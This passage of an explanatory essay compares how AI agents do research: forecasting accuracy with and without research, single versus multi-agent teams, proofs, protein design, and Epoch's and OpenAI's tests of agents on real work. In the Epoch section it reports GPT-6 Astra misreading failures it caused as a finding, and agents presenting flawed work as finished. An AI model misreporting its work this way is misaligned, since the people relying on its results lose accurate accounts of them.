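Research helped all eight models in every setting. It added nearly as much as everything GPT-6 Astra could do from memory, and almost four times as much for Kimi K3. The questions, date and prompt stayed the same, except that the GPT-6 models declined a few mostly political questions. But the amount of thinking changed, because an agent that could make up to 100 tool calls could also reflect on each result. Some of the gain in the last column may therefore come from extra reasoning. Measuring how much would require a memory-only agent with the same number of tokens.

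Models that read more tended to gain more from research. Across the eight models, the gain had a correlation of 0.83 with pages read per question, but only 0.24 with accuracy from memory. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate from memory, read less than one page per question and gained relatively little. A confident node may likewise skip research that would have helped.

For 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a betting site, from about a minute before the cutoff. From memory, every model did worse than the market, but with research the best three did slightly better. One would expect this if traders' main advantage was having read the news.

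The archive alone provided about four-fifths of the total gain, so saved copies of old news can replace much of a forecaster's research. Live search mattered more for technology, health and culture, where the decisive page was often on a company's or regulator's website and missing from the archive. On weather questions, the average model did no better than always answering 50 percent, even with full access, which fits Heninger and Johnson's argument about chaos.

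Research also made some forecasts worse. Counting a question as failed when the models' average error exceeded 0.25, 41 questions failed only without research, 11 failed only with it, and 76 failed either way. In several cases Wang and colleagues traced, the models had the right evidence and misused it. They trusted a specific launch date from social media over a newer official statement, and they applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. For one film, every published forecast of its opening takings was too high. Splitting such questions among more nodes could catch the coin error, but for the film it would only bring in more forecasts that were too high.

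### One agent or several

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. The team also used more tokens, probably almost four times as many. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. In the company's analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores.

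The subagents may still be useful, because a single agent's working context fills up and the agent may not be able to use four times as many tokens well. But Anthropic's figures don't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, all with the same tools and token limits. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.9 percent better than one agent. On research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the same kind of team did only 0.2 percent better than one agent, and a team whose members communicated directly did 9.2 percent better. On planning problems where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by between 39 and 70 percent.

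These results match what we would expect from the chain of archive records. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task's problems. If this holds for newer models, teams will be most useful when there is too much material for one agent to read in the time available, or when speed matters more than total token use.

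A larger trial in 2026 more closely resembled a scientific community. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in human-run laboratories, and each typically led one study. They exchanged 9,500 messages containing criticism, code and methods. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20 percent of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers.

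The trial did not include isolated agents with the same budget, so it can't show whether the conversations improved the research. The agents corrected many of their own claims in public. But when reviewers saw only the text of a paper, the agents often overstated what a null result showed and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code and examining the data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text. This suggests that, in a tree, one node with the files may check work better than several nodes discussing a summary.

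### Proofs and proteins

Large teams of agents have been most impressive in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This result follows from the equations, so measuring a real fluid could not have settled it. A computer could check the proof, so the agents didn't need to rely on each other's claims.

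Outside sources can still matter a great deal in mathematics. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the hint was valuable, but it only saved the agents reasoning. A published lemma can likewise save a team years of effort.

Protein design gave a different result. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, which a laboratory then had to make and test. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature, although all of them had looked promising enough to test.

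Suppose each design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding. A closed tree that can't tell good designs from bad ones should assign each a probability of 0.11, which gives an expected squared error of 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. An accurate test removes nearly all of that error. Testing 26 designs also gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds, while having 26 more copies of the designer vote on a single candidate would help very little.

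Some of this may be a reasoning gap, since whether two molecules bind depends on physical laws that scientists largely know. But no feasible computer can do the full calculation, so a tree of realistic size still needs the laboratory test.

Models that have learned from earlier measurements can predict some results that would otherwise have to be measured. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a method that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model found for predicting the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies. The method accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it was tried on. Biologists could use such predictions to do fewer experiments, but they would still need some to find out which predictions are wrong.

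### Good access and poor judgment

An agent may have every source it needs and still do poor research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

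While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It had designed the experiment and had the results, so it could have worked out everything essential without another source by asking why so many answers were missing. A tree could help with this kind of error by having one node look for faults in the experiment before anyone interprets the results.

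*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the next round, in which none of the six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The two leading models were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the real tasks, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Splitting the work might keep them from settling for a first attempt, because different nodes can make separate attempts. But someone must then choose among those attempts, and the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A tree made of copies of one model could easily repeat that preference at every level.

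*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which access to experiments wasn't enough either. Agents had to invent a new training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the improvement. They could have gotten the evidence they needed by running the right experiment, so they probably failed mainly because they didn't think of it. This reasoning gap kept them from closing the information gap.

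OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that would take four to eight hours. Rates still varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.
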